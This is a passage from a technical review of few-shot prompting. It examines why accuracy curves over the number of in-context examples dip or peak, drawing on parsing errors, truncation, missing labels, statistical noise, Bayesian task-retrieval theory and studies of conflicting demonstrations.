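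Unreadable answers are common outside this experiment too. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. On mathematics problems, the largest Llama 3 model broke this format more than 60 percent of the time, which lowered its accuracy by 29 points. The failure rate varied with model family, model size and task type. Readable answers could also lose marks when the program compared them with the reference answer. Gemma 3 27B gave almost no unreadable answers on reading comprehension but lost 28.7 points because its answers were too wordy to match.

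These models had no examples in their prompts, so the experiment can't show how the failure rate changes with k, but it does show that two models' curves can differ because the models write their answers differently. The newest models have the same problem. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistic puzzles, a more lenient parser raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1 and didn't change the scores of runs that were already well formatted.

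### Prompts and answers that get cut off

A prompt longer than the model's context window loses some of its text, which may include the instruction or the question. In *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that the average score of GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, fell when they used 16 examples. They traced the fall to the model's maximum input length and found that the problem began at eight examples. They then gave GPT2-XL four examples and the other models eight.

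An experimenter who did not check the prompt lengths would have reported an inverted U. Short examples rarely overflow today's context windows, but long documents or programs still can.

A limit on answer length can cause a similar error. If adding examples makes a model explain its answers more often, a 20-token limit will cut off more answers before they reach the label. Measured accuracy then falls even though the model has only become wordier.

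### Missing labels and the order of examples

A prompt with one, two or three examples can't cover all four news categories. Five or eight examples can, and Llama 3.3 70B scored higher with those two counts than with any other nonzero count. Part of the U could therefore come from which categories the examples covered, rather than how many examples there were.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) measured how accurately models use a label that is missing from the examples. Three models saw eight examples, then classified short descriptions as dog, cat, bird or fish. When the examples covered all four animals, accuracy was between 78 and 92 percent. When no example had the label "dog", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 1, 44 and 46 percent. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of permitted answers.

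These models had at most 8 billion weights and had not been trained to follow instructions. In a related test with an instruction-tuned Llama, putting the prompt in the model's usual chat format greatly weakened the effect. Dwivedi and Soni's models were larger or better trained to follow instructions, and the instruction in their prompt named all four categories. Llama 3.3 70B must have used at least one of the two categories missing at k = 2, because its F1 was 0.635 and could not have exceeded about 0.39 otherwise. Gemini did best with two categories missing.

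There could still be a weaker bias against the missing labels, which would make recall lower for the missing categories than for the others at k = 2. Dwivedi and Soni report each category's scores only as averages over all six example counts, so we can't check for this difference.

They describe the U as previously undocumented, but GPT-3 had shown a dip and recovery on the same news task years before. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested a version with 2.7 billion parameters on five random sets of examples. The model's average accuracy was 44.7 percent with no examples, 33.0 with one, 43.3 with four and 50.8 with eight. They found that such drops occurred because a model given one example often repeated its label.

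To correct for this, they had the model classify the meaningless text "N/A", measured its bias towards each label, and adjusted its probabilities to cancel that bias. This shrank the drop at one example from 11.7 points to 3.6. In GPT-3's largest version, accuracy rose from 43.9 to 62.1 percent with the first example, so there was no drop to correct.

The order of the examples can matter as much as their labels. When Zhao and colleagues rearranged sets of four film reviews, accuracy ranged from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. The model tended to repeat the last example's label. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it predicted "negative" almost 90 percent of the time.

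Dwivedi and Soni sorted their examples by category at every count to control for such effects, but the category of the last example can still change with k, and the direction of the bias can change with it. The risk may be small for Llama 3.3 70B. Khrapunova (2025), in *Bridging Zero-Shot and Fine-Tuned Performance in Text Classification through Retrieval-Augmented Prompting*, gave it ten examples on the same task, and reversing their order barely changed its accuracy.

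### One set of examples or many

Dwivedi and Soni appear to have used a single set of examples at each count. If the two example articles at k = 2 were poor, they could account for the whole dip. Testing on more news stories would not reveal this, because the same two examples would precede every story.

*Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* describes a way to separate the effect of the number of examples from the effects of their choice and order. The researchers drew five random sets of 20 examples, put each set in 20 different random orders, and tested the model after adding each example. This gave 100 curves for every combination of eight models and eight datasets. Within a curve, the prompt for k = 5 had the same first four examples as the prompt for k = 4, so only the fifth example could account for a difference in performance.

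Most of the average improvement came within the first eight examples, and then the average levelled off. But the individual curves kept jumping up and down all the way to 20 examples, and the best number of examples in a given curve could be anywhere from 1 to 20. The plateau appears only in the average, because the individual curves peak in different places.

The averaged curve predicts how well a randomly chosen prompt will do. A user with one fixed prompt gets results closer to an individual curve, whose rises and dips may not recur with different examples.

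The largest model in that experiment was Llama 2 13B. Newer models' scores also vary, though perhaps less. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) lists few-shot scores for Llama 3.1 70B with a spread of about 4 to 6 points. The model's zero-shot score has no spread, presumably because that prompt contains no examples to vary.

### Peaks that arise by chance

The choice of test articles adds errors of its own. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 0.88 with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples, so that its real curve is flat. Each score measured on 200 articles has a standard error of

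√(0.88 × 0.12 / 200) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. If the experimenter used 200 new articles for each count, the six scores would be independent. The highest of six independent scores is on average 1.27 standard errors above their mean, and the highest and lowest are 2.53 standard errors apart. The flat curve would therefore typically spread over 5.8 points, with a "peak" 2.9 points above the mean. In the real experiment, Gemini's scores covered a range of 3.6 points and GPT-4o-mini's a range of 7.2.

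Researchers usually test every count on the same articles, as Dwivedi and Soni did, which makes false peaks smaller. The model may mislabel an article that could belong to either business or technology at all six counts, which lowers the whole curve without bending it. Only articles that the model gets right at one count and wrong at another can create a bend.

If the scores were independent and accuracy were 0.88, any two example counts would differ in this way on about 42 of every 200 articles. If they differ on only ten or eleven, the correlation between the scores is about 0.75. That correlation multiplies the expected spread by √(1 − 0.75), or one half, which reduces it to 2.9 points and the false peak to about 1.5 points.

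McNemar's test compares two example counts on the same articles using only the articles whose result changed. Suppose that using two examples corrects nine wrong answers but makes three correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 3 points, but twelve tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 15 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

Even when the peak is real, its height is probably exaggerated, because the experimenter picked the highest of several noisy scores. Retesting on a fresh set of articles gives a fairer estimate. The number of articles needed depends on the size of the gain worth detecting. A later section shows how to calculate it.

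Reusing the test articles does not reduce errors from the choice of examples. Suppose that choice changes the score with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each count gets one independent set of examples. The highest and lowest scores among the five counts above zero will then differ by almost 12 points on average, even if the true curve is flat and the supply of test articles is unlimited.

### How much of the U is left

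The drop from Llama 3.3 70B's zero-shot score is well supported for the prompts in this experiment. Its F1 without examples is 0.907, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.864 to 0.945, while the interval with two examples is 0.574 to 0.694. All five scores with examples are below the zero-shot score, and they average 0.735, about 17 points lower. If the choice of examples moves scores by about 5 points, it is very unlikely to explain that gap.

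Evidence from other work is mixed on how far this result extends. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) tested Llama models from 1B to 70B, including Llama 3.3 70B, on whether a sentence argues for a topic, argues against it, or makes no argument. Giving the models three fixed examples usually did not improve performance over giving none and sometimes clearly lowered it, perhaps because the examples represented the range of arguments poorly.

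On AG News itself, however, Khrapunova found that examples helped Llama 3.3 70B. The ten examples were labelled articles retrieved for their similarity to the one being classified. The best prompts raised the accuracy of the three models in that experiment from 84–85 percent to 88–90 percent. Dwivedi and Soni's conclusion that examples bring this model no net benefit on this task is therefore too broad, because they showed this only for their own examples.

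The recovery is less certain than the drop. Dwivedi and Soni compared k = 2, 5 and 8 with k = 0 but never with each other, so they did not test the rise that makes the curve a U. The interval at five examples, 0.726 to 0.840, is entirely above the interval at two, so the choice of test articles probably doesn't explain the rise. But these intervals don't account for variation from the choice of examples. The five scores with examples have a standard deviation of about 6 points, close to the variation other researchers see when they change only the examples. The curve could equally well be a single drop followed by noise, and the missing labels may have deepened the dip at low example counts.

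A better experiment would use 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 examples, with equal numbers from each category, and test each count with many random sets in random order. If the score still fell and then recovered, neither missing labels nor one bad set could explain it. A real early dip is possible in theory, for reasons given in the next section.

Dwivedi and Soni propose that a few examples lead a capable model to reason about the examples instead of naming the category, and that further examples bring back short answers. They did not measure the model's reasoning or attention. With one to three examples, the second parser found a category in every answer within the 20-token limit, so the model had little room to reason at length. When Khrapunova made models reason before classifying, their scores fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points, much less than the 27 points Llama lost at two examples.

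Their explanation for Llama 4 Scout is equally untested. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network, called experts. They say it scored better with even numbers of examples than with odd ones, but in their table it scored 0.695 with both one example and eight. They suggest that different prompts may activate different experts, but they did not record which experts the model used. Using a different set of examples at each count would produce the same kind of zigzag.

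### Checks before believing a bend

A peak or dip in a published curve deserves more trust the more of these conditions it meets:

- The researchers report the parse failure rate for every model and every count, and the bend remains when a more forgiving parser, or a person, scores the same outputs.
- Every prompt fits in the context window, and the limit on answer length leaves room for a wordy reply.
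- Each count above zero covers all the labels, in similar proportions. Where there are too many labels for that, the researchers report accuracy separately for the labels that the examples show and those they leave out.
- Several random sets of examples, each in several orders, give the same bend. The plot should include the individual curves or at least their spread.
- Larger prompts keep the examples from smaller ones and add to them.
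- A paired test compares the two sides of the bend directly. For a U, this means testing the recovery against the lowest point as well as the lowest point against zero examples.
- The bend is bigger than a flat curve would show by chance, given the number of counts tested, and it reappears on new test items.

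## What an added example tells the model

A model has to work out which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. A few examples may be enough to identify a task that appeared in its training data, and more will add little. The model needs more examples when the task is new, because it also has to work out the rule. The first examples can also lead the model to infer the wrong task, which could cause a real early dip in performance like the one Dwivedi and Soni suspected in Llama 3.3 70B.

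### Inferring the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as Bayesian inference, which means revising the probabilities of competing explanations as evidence comes in. Its example prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Its training text includes many short biographies, where a nationality often follows a name. To predict the next word of any document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, and it uses the same ability to complete the prompt.

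For a list of possible tasks, the model's answer is a weighted average:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum covers every candidate task, and p(task | prompt) is the weight of that task. With no examples, the weight is the task's prior probability, which depends on how common the task was in training. Each example multiplies a task's weight by the probability that the task would produce that example, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. If each example is twice as probable under the right task as under another task, ten examples multiply the odds in favor of the right task by 1,024. A task learned in training therefore needs few examples, and the curve levels off once the task's weight is close to 1.

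A list of examples is an odd document, however. In a biography, an occupation usually follows "German", not another person's name, so every join between examples is improbable text. Xie and colleagues proved that the answers still become as accurate as possible, as the number of examples grows without limit, if for every rival task

Σⱼ KLⱼ > error from the start of an example + error from the separator

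KLⱼ measures how differently the right task and the rival task predict the j-th token of an example. Each example must provide more information about the task than is lost at the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples help because they contain more tokens per join.

The proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and assigns some probability to the right task. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small models trained on artificial text from five sources with different statistics. Accuracy rose with the length of the examples and with their number, up to 64. Extra examples made no difference when the training text had only one source, and the models failed when the examples came from sources absent from training.

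Models that predicted text equally well did not always gain equally from examples. In one test, a transformer and an LSTM (an older design) predicted the training text equally well, but with 64 examples the transformer answered 81 percent of questions correctly and the LSTM answered 96 percent.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy settings like these to large models used in practice.

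### Retrieving a known task and learning a new one

Xie and colleagues' small models could pick out a known task but not learn a new one. Lin and Lee analyse an ideal learner that can do both. In their setting, an input x is a list of numbers, and the answer is y = w·x plus some noise, where the coefficients w are the rule. The training tasks form clusters. Cluster m has a central rule wₘ, typical inputs around μₘ and a share πₘ of all tasks, and the tasks within it have rules close to wₘ. After k examples, the learner predicts

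prediction = x · Σ π̃ₘw̃ₘ

The tildes mark values that the examples have changed, in two ways.

The weights change from πₘ to π̃ₘ, which Lin and Lee call re-weighting. A cluster gains weight if its typical inputs resemble those in the prompt and its rule predicts the examples' labels. The question is one of those inputs, so it affects the weights even when there are no examples.

The central rules also shift from wₘ to w̃ₘ. If the rule has a single coefficient,

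w̃ₘ = (wₘ + δ Σ xᵢyᵢ) / (1 + δ Σ xᵢ²)

where δ is the variance of the rules within a cluster divided by the variance of the label noise. With no examples, w̃ₘ equals wₘ. With very many examples, every cluster arrives at the same rule, the one that best fits the examples, wherever it started.

A model is in the task retrieval stage when re-weighting affects its answer more than shifting does, and in the task learning stage when shifting has the larger effect. Retrieval usually comes first because the effects of successive examples on the weights multiply, while each example shifts the central rules only slightly when δ is small. Both πₘ and δ depend on the training data, so given the same examples, one model can still be retrieving a familiar task while another has begun to learn the new one.

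### How early examples can mislead

Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of an apple and its Korean translation, followed by an English question about the colour of a banana. The model should have translated the second question, but it replied in Korean that bananas are yellow. It apparently retrieved the task of question answering because the input was a question.

Their early-ascent theorem states when such a mistake makes a few examples worse than none. Let w* be the rule behind the examples, μ* the average of their inputs, τ² the variance of those inputs and d the number of coefficients. In training, inputs vary around their cluster's average with variance s², and the label noise has variance σ². The most misleading cluster, α, is the one with the smallest value of

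mismatch = |μₘ − μ*|² / 2s² + [((wₘ − w*)·μ*)² + dτ²|wₘ − w*|²] / 2σ²

The part before the plus sign is large if the cluster's inputs look unlike those in the prompt, and the part after it is large if the cluster's rule gives wrong answers. Suppose that following cluster α's rule would give a larger average error than answering without examples:

E[(prediction without examples − w*·x)²] < E[(w_α·x − w*·x)²]

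If the clusters are tight enough, the average error is higher for some k ≥ 1 than for k = 0. A few examples increase the error when the familiar task they most resemble leads to worse predictions than the model makes with no examples.

In one of Lin and Lee's cases, the right rule is y = x and the inputs are around +1. One familiar cluster has inputs around +1 but the opposite rule, y = −x. The other has the right rule but inputs around −1. Under their settings (s² = τ² = 1 and σ² = 4), the mismatch is 1 for the cluster with the wrong rule and 2 for the cluster with the right one, so a typical example multiplies the odds of the wrong cluster by about 2.7. The wrong coefficient shifts far more slowly. With δ at 0.000625, 32 examples move it only from −1 to about −0.92, and it takes about 800 to reach zero. In Lin and Lee's calculations, the error rose up to about 32 examples as the misleading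 cluster gained weight, then fell at larger counts.

### A U-shaped curve from three tasks

A model can also recover without learning anything new, by retrieving a task that was rare in its training. In this invented example, "fit" is the relative probability of each example under a task, and "accuracy" is how often that task's answer is the one the user wants.

| Task | Prior | Fit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
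| Usual | 0.60 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Decoy | 0.39 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Intended | 0.01 | 0.9 | 95% |

The decoy's answers are worse than the usual task's, but it fits the examples better because fit depends on the inputs as well as the labels. After one example, the products of prior and fit are 0.12, 0.195 and 0.009, which sum to 0.324. The decoy's weight is 0.195/0.324, or 60 percent. If the model follows each task in proportion to its weight, its expected accuracy is 0.37 × 80 + 0.60 × 20 + 0.03 × 95, or about 44 percent.

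| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of usual task | 60% | 37% | 19% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Weight of decoy | 39% | 60% | 75% | 76% | 26% | 0% |
| Weight of intended task | 1% | 3% | 6% | 21% | 74% | 100% |
| Expected accuracy | 57% | 44% | 36% | 37% | 75% | 95% |
| Expected accuracy if the priors are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 | 64% | 59% | 62% | 78% | 93% | 95% |

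Every example adds weight to the intended task, even while accuracy is falling. Accuracy falls because weight also shifts from the usual task to the decoy, which is less accurate. The model doesn't exceed its zero-shot score until the seventh example.

The last row shows a model whose training included the intended task more often. The examples and their fits are the same, but the dip is only about five points and ends by the fourth example. If the prompt has room for just four examples, the best count is zero for the original model and four for this one.

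### GPT-3's dip on LAMBADA

Lin and Lee's real-world case of early ascent is GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell from 76.2 percent with no examples to 72.5 with one, then rose to 86.4 with several. Nothing in the passage indicates that one word will end it, so a model that simply continues the text also gives probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues solved this by turning the examples into fill-in-the-blank questions, which show that the answer is a single word.

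The zero-shot prompt did not use the fill-in-the-blank format, so the drop from 76.2 to 72.5 combines the effect of one example with the effect of the new format. Brown and colleagues suggest that models may need several examples to recognise the format. That agrees with the Bayesian account, in which the model can still interpret the prompt in several ways after one example. But a zero-shot test in the same format would be needed to show whether the example itself lowered the score.

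On the same passages, several examples raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. The smallest model may never have identified the pattern, in which case the new layout would only have hurt its accuracy.

### Other causes of an early dip

Xie and colleagues also found a dip with their artificial data. With twelve sources and more predictable text, adding a few examples lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level, and adding more brought it back up. They suspect that the unnatural joins between examples cause the dip, whereas Lin and Lee blame misleading inputs. Making the joins look more natural should reduce the dip if Xie and colleagues are right, but make little difference if Lin and Lee are right.

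A single example can also bias a model towards that example's label, as Zhao and colleagues found with GPT-3. Dikaios and colleagues saw this in newer models on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. With one example, performance depended on the example's label in every model except Mistral, and Phi-4 gave the same answer to every question in MNLI, a set with three possible answers. An ideal learner that began with no idea how common each answer was would, after seeing one label, raise its estimate for that answer only from a third to a half.

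If a model retrieves the wrong task, its wrong answers should be right answers to some other task, like GPT-3.5's remark about bananas. Dwivedi and Soni report no such pattern for Llama 3.3 70B. Their prompt also spelled out the task, and the model already did well without examples, so it was unlikely to mistake the task for another when examples were added. Wrong retrieval is therefore a possible but unlikely explanation for the dip in its performance.

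### Why wrong labels can help at first

If examples mainly help a model retrieve a task it already knows, their labels may not need to be right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this with six language models on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set lowered scores by at most 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. In most of their follow-up tests, even labels that were always wrong preserved at least 92 percent of the examples' benefit.

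Other parts of the examples mattered more. Most models lost 3 to 16 points when the inputs were replaced with sentences from an unrelated collection. Models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the label set. Min and colleagues also found that scores rose little after eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random. Like Dwivedi and Soni, they suggest that a few examples are enough to show the format and the labels. They think more examples mainly help to teach the link between inputs and labels. If so, a model that makes little use of that link will level off after fewer examples.

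Lin and Lee predicted that this tolerance of wrong labels would end as the number of examples grew. A model would first improve as it retrieved the right task, then get worse as it began to learn the wrong labels. Performance would follow an inverted U even if the length of the prompt did no harm.

They showed this in GPT-4 with a disguised sum. Each example had two two-digit numbers separated by a question mark in brackets, and the result was always one more than their sum, as in 48(?)73=122. They scored each answer twice, once against the ordinary sum and once against the sum plus one. The last row of the table, calculated from the other two rows, gives the share of answers that matched neither.

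| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Error on addition plus one | 100% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| Wrong by both standards | 75.0% | 34.5% | 29.8% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 1.9% |

The effect of adding examples on GPT-4's performance depended on what the examples were supposed to teach. Its performance on ordinary addition peaked at two examples and then fell, while its performance on addition plus one kept improving up to 16 examples.

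At k = 0, three of the four sample GPT-4 replies that Lin and Lee print are requests for the missing rule or examples rather than numbers, so the high error there does not mean that GPT-4 was bad at adding. The first examples showed that the question mark probably meant addition, and later ones showed that the rule differed slightly from addition.

Their theorem for such cases limits the error with a sum of terms. Some shrink exponentially as the model identifies the familiar task. Another grows with the number of examples:

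gap × min{1, [2kδ(1 + τ²)]²}

Here the gap is the average squared difference between the answers the user wants and those the examples teach. The term grows with the square of k until it equals the whole gap. It reaches that limit with fewer examples in a model with a larger δ, so a model that learns new rules readily is also more easily misled by wrong ones.

Random labels also hurt performance in longer prompts. Lin and Lee used the same five classification datasets as Min and colleagues but went beyond that study's limit of 32 examples, using models with longer context windows: Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Llama 2 and GPT-4. With random labels, the error began to rise after far fewer examples than with correct labels. Prompts with correct labels are just as long, so length can't explain the difference. Min and colleagues' result therefore holds for short prompts but not in general.

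Liu found another exception, this time in short prompts. When every example had the same label, the accuracy of small models fell to 12 percent or less. Even this may be reasonable inference, since a learner that has seen only "cat" has some reason to expect "cat" again. In another test, the labels were five nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave 42 to 67 percent of their probability to those words and less than 0.2 percent to the correct answer, "dog".

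Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative, but that depends on which hypotheses the learner allows. If the labels could be arbitrary codes, the learner can infer from the nonsense words which codes to use. The result does count against the narrower idea that models use the examples only to identify a familiar task and then answer in its usual words.

### How training changes the shape

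If training sets the balance between retrieval and learning, changing the training should change how performance varies with the number of examples. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) tests this with small transformers trained on random sequences of symbols. Each sequence was generated from one of a fixed set of tables, which gave the probability of each next symbol based only on the current one. A model could continue a sequence by matching it to a table memorised in training, or by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself.

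With 32 tables and enough training, the models showed the early dip. They relied on memorised tables in short prompts and on the sequence itself in longer ones. They also produced the inverted U when the researchers shuffled the symbols in a prompt. In a short prompt, the models could still identify the right table from the frequency of each symbol, but in a long one they learned the shuffled order and performed worse.

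The number of tables and the length of training determined which method a model used. Models trained on few tables could only retrieve memorised ones. Those trained on many learned to handle unfamiliar sequences, but some lost this ability with further training as they came to rely on memorised tables. Two models with the same design can therefore differ in how their performance changes as examples are added to the same prompt. Large language models train on far messier text, so these experiments show that the mechanism works but not how much of the difference between models such as Llama and Mistral it explains.

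### What the theory rules out

An ideal learner can always ignore an extra example, so adding one cannot make it worse on average. Viering and Loog trace this result to the total evidence theorem, under which using all the available observations gives the best expected outcome. The result requires a correct prior, meaning that tasks occur as often as the learner expects. It applies to the average over those tasks, so the error on a particular task can still rise.

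The three-task example shows why the two statements are consistent. The intended task has a prior of 1 percent, so if that prior is correct, only one prompt in a hundred uses that task. On those prompts, an ideal learner loses accuracy for a few examples, but its gains on the other tasks more than make up for the loss.

*On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) gives related results for classical estimators that use no prior. It includes proofs by versions of GPT-5.2 Pro that, for several common families of probability distribution, each additional observation reduces the average error, but by less than the one before.

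In the model of *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), a task has d unknown features, and once the prompt contains a large number of examples n, adding another lowers the error by about d/n². This benefit shrinks quickly but never becomes negative. If each example also added a fixed amount c to the error, the best number of examples would be roughly √(d/c), so a task with four times as many unknown features would need only twice as many examples.

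An instruction can supply some of the same information as examples, but its value depends on how many examples the prompt already has. In one calculation from that work, describing three of a task's five features helped as much as adding about three examples to a prompt with none, or 44 to a prompt with 100. Without examples, most of the error came from the two features the description left out, so describing the other three precisely made little difference.

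The theory also implies that, on a particular task, each new example raises the right task's weight on average, provided the examples are correct and the right task is among those considered. This is because the right task predicts its own examples better than the mixture of all tasks does. A misleading task can take weight from another wrong one, as the decoy did, but only while the right task's weight is small. Once the right task has 95 percent of the weight, the others can lower the score by only a few points.

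So a steep fall in performance after hundreds of correct, relevant examples must have another cause. The Gemini models' decline in code translation is probably an example of this, because they could clearly do the task. The late drop on MagpieMath is less clear, because some of its machine-generated answers may be wrong.

If adding examples makes a model perform worse, the examples may be wrong, conflicting or irrelevant, or the model may handle long prompts badly. The assumptions about the task may also be false. Sellke and Yin note that more data can make even simple estimators worse when the process that produced the data is not one the estimators allow for.

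### Slower gains are not losses

Compared with an ideal learner, real models use long prompts less efficiently than short ones. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured this difference with small transformers that predicted the values of a wavy curve from noisy points. The number of waves that made up the curve varied from prompt to prompt. The transformers were trained on prompts with up to 50 examples and tested on prompts with up to 100. Joo and Klabjan compared them with the best possible Bayesian method, which averages over every possible number of waves.

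For easy accuracy targets, which took an average of 19 examples or fewer, the transformers needed at most 1.1 times as many examples as the ideal method. For the hardest targets, they needed about 1.45 times as many. They also did worse than simpler statistical methods that choose a single number of waves and fit that many. At high targets, the transformers did not match the best of these methods in about a fifth of the settings tested, even with three times as many examples.

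None of this means that extra examples did harm. The transformers' error kept falling as the number of examples rose. Joo and Klabjan divide the error, apart from unavoidable noise, into two parts:

error with k examples = ideal learner's error + model's excess error

The ideal learner's error never rises with the number of examples, k. If the model's excess error over the ideal stays constant as k grows, its total error still falls, but levels off at a higher value. Suppose the ideal error is 1/k and the excess is 0.01. The ideal learner needs 20 examples to reach an error of 0.05, and the model needs 25. To reach 0.02, the ideal learner needs 50 and the model needs 100. The model's error never gets down to 0.01, but the hundredth example still reduces it. So even if the model falls further behind the ideal learner in the number of examples it needs to reach the same error, that isn't evidence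 of an inverted U.

Adding examples worsens performance only when the excess error grows faster than the ideal error shrinks. In Joo and Klabjan's tests, the excess error stayed within a modest range up to about twice the training length, then rose sharply. Larger transformers and longer training prompts reduced the excess error, but it followed the same pattern in long prompts.

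## Wrong, conflicting and poorly matched examples

Four of the models that classified software requirements got worse after only a few hundred words of examples, so the examples themselves may have caused the decline. The news-sorting task can illustrate four ways this happens.

| Problem | In the news task | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A cup final labelled Business | Calling other sports stories Business |
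| Conflicting rules | One chipmaker's results labelled Business, another's labelled Science/Technology | Following the rule the user did not intend |
| Irrelevant example | A film review labelled Positive | Answering "Positive" |
| Copied surface feature | Every Business story mentions a sum of money | Calling a footballer's transfer fee Business |

Checking the examples one at a time can reveal a wrong answer. Even when every answer is defensible, examples can conflict with one another or be poorly matched to the question. *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025) similarly distinguishes pools that mix several tasks from pools with flipped labels.

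Models can tolerate many wrong answers in a short prompt, as Min and colleagues found with random labels. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), performance hardly changed until more than 40 percent of the examples were wrong. Errors near the end of the list lowered performance more than early ones, and correct examples placed after an early error partly offset its effect. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) proposes that examples help a model discard information the task doesn't need. Models discarded less of this information when the labels were wrong, and discarded too much when a label was missing from the examples.

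### One bad example among eight

A model that already knows a task can fall back on that knowledge when an example is wrong. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, removed this safety net by using two tasks that models could do only by following the examples. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which:

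```
8 ? 5 = 13
2 ? 7 = 9
9 ? 3 = 6
4 ? 6 = 10
7 ? 2 =
```

Addition fits every solved line except the third, which fits subtraction. The right answer is 9, but a model misled by the third line would answer 5. The other task used invented words. Most examples might show that a word means "purple", while one shows that it means "blue".

The researchers tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts of four, six and eight examples. They corrupted one example at a time, trying every position in the list. A single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy fell even when the prompt also contained seven correct examples, and even though the models could reason in writing before they answered.

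In the operator task, the mistakes caused by a corrupted example usually copied it. When the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3 4B used the corrupted operator 81 percent of the time and Llama 3.2 3B did so 71 percent of the time.

An ideal learner would rarely make this mistake. Suppose it considers the three operators equally likely at first, and expects each example to show the correct operator 90 percent of the time and each of the other two 5 percent of the time. After three additions and one subtraction, the odds of addition against subtraction are (0.90/0.05)², or 324 to 1. After seven additions and one subtraction, they are about 34 million to 1.

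Jiao and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to detect each operator from the vectors in each layer. With one corrupted example in the prompt, the probes detected signs of both operators in the early and middle layers. The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts a layer's vector into word probabilities as though that layer were the last. They found that the models became confident in an operator only in the late layers. In one case, the corrupted example lowered the probability of the right operator near the last layer from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong one from zero to 0.22.

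They traced the failure to two kinds of attention head, a head being one of the averages that a layer computes in parallel:

- Vulnerability heads, mostly in early and middle layers, give a lot of attention to particular positions in the list, and their output changes sharply when the example there is corrupted. A head's score is its attention to the position multiplied by this change.
- Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, lose the most support for the right operator over the wrong one when a corrupted example appears.

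To check that these heads caused the errors, the researchers masked 5, 8 or 10 of them, which removes their effect on the answer. The table gives the largest improvement for each model on corrupted operator prompts.

| Model | Masking vulnerability heads | Masking susceptible heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

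Masking random heads lowered accuracy instead, so the chosen heads do contribute to the errors. But the paper's headline recovery of "over 10%" occurred in only two models, and it is a relative gain, so a model with 60 percent accuracy would rise to about 67 percent rather than 70. The result also depended on the number of heads masked. In Llama 3.2 3B, masking eight vulnerability heads gave the 11.1 percent gain, while masking five gave none.

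The late heads seem to be less task-specific than the early ones. In Qwen3 4B, the two tasks shared 10 of the 20 most susceptible heads and 4 of the 20 most vulnerable. Masking the susceptible heads identified using the invented words improved performance on the operator task by an average of 3.8 percent across the models.

These results suggest how adding examples could hurt performance even when the error rate stays the same. If 5 percent of a pool is wrong, a prompt with four random examples has a 19 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a prompt with 32 has an 81 percent chance. The number of correct examples also grows, so a model that follows the majority should still improve, but one that gives too much weight to a single conflicting example may not.

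But conflicting examples can't explain every decline. When all the examples were correct, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the operator task fell from 83 percent with four examples to 69 percent with six, then rose to 75 percent with eight. The other three models stayed level or improved.

### Correct examples that mislead

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* measures an example's usefulness as the error without it minus the error with it. A correct example can have a negative value, meaning that it increases the error. In the paper's main experiment, models classified film reviews as positive or negative after seeing 32 examples. The researchers kept the number of examples at 32 but replaced some with edited versions, correcting the labels to match. For instance, they might change a sentence that calls a film wonderful to one saying that the writer can't call it wonderful, and change its label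 to negative.

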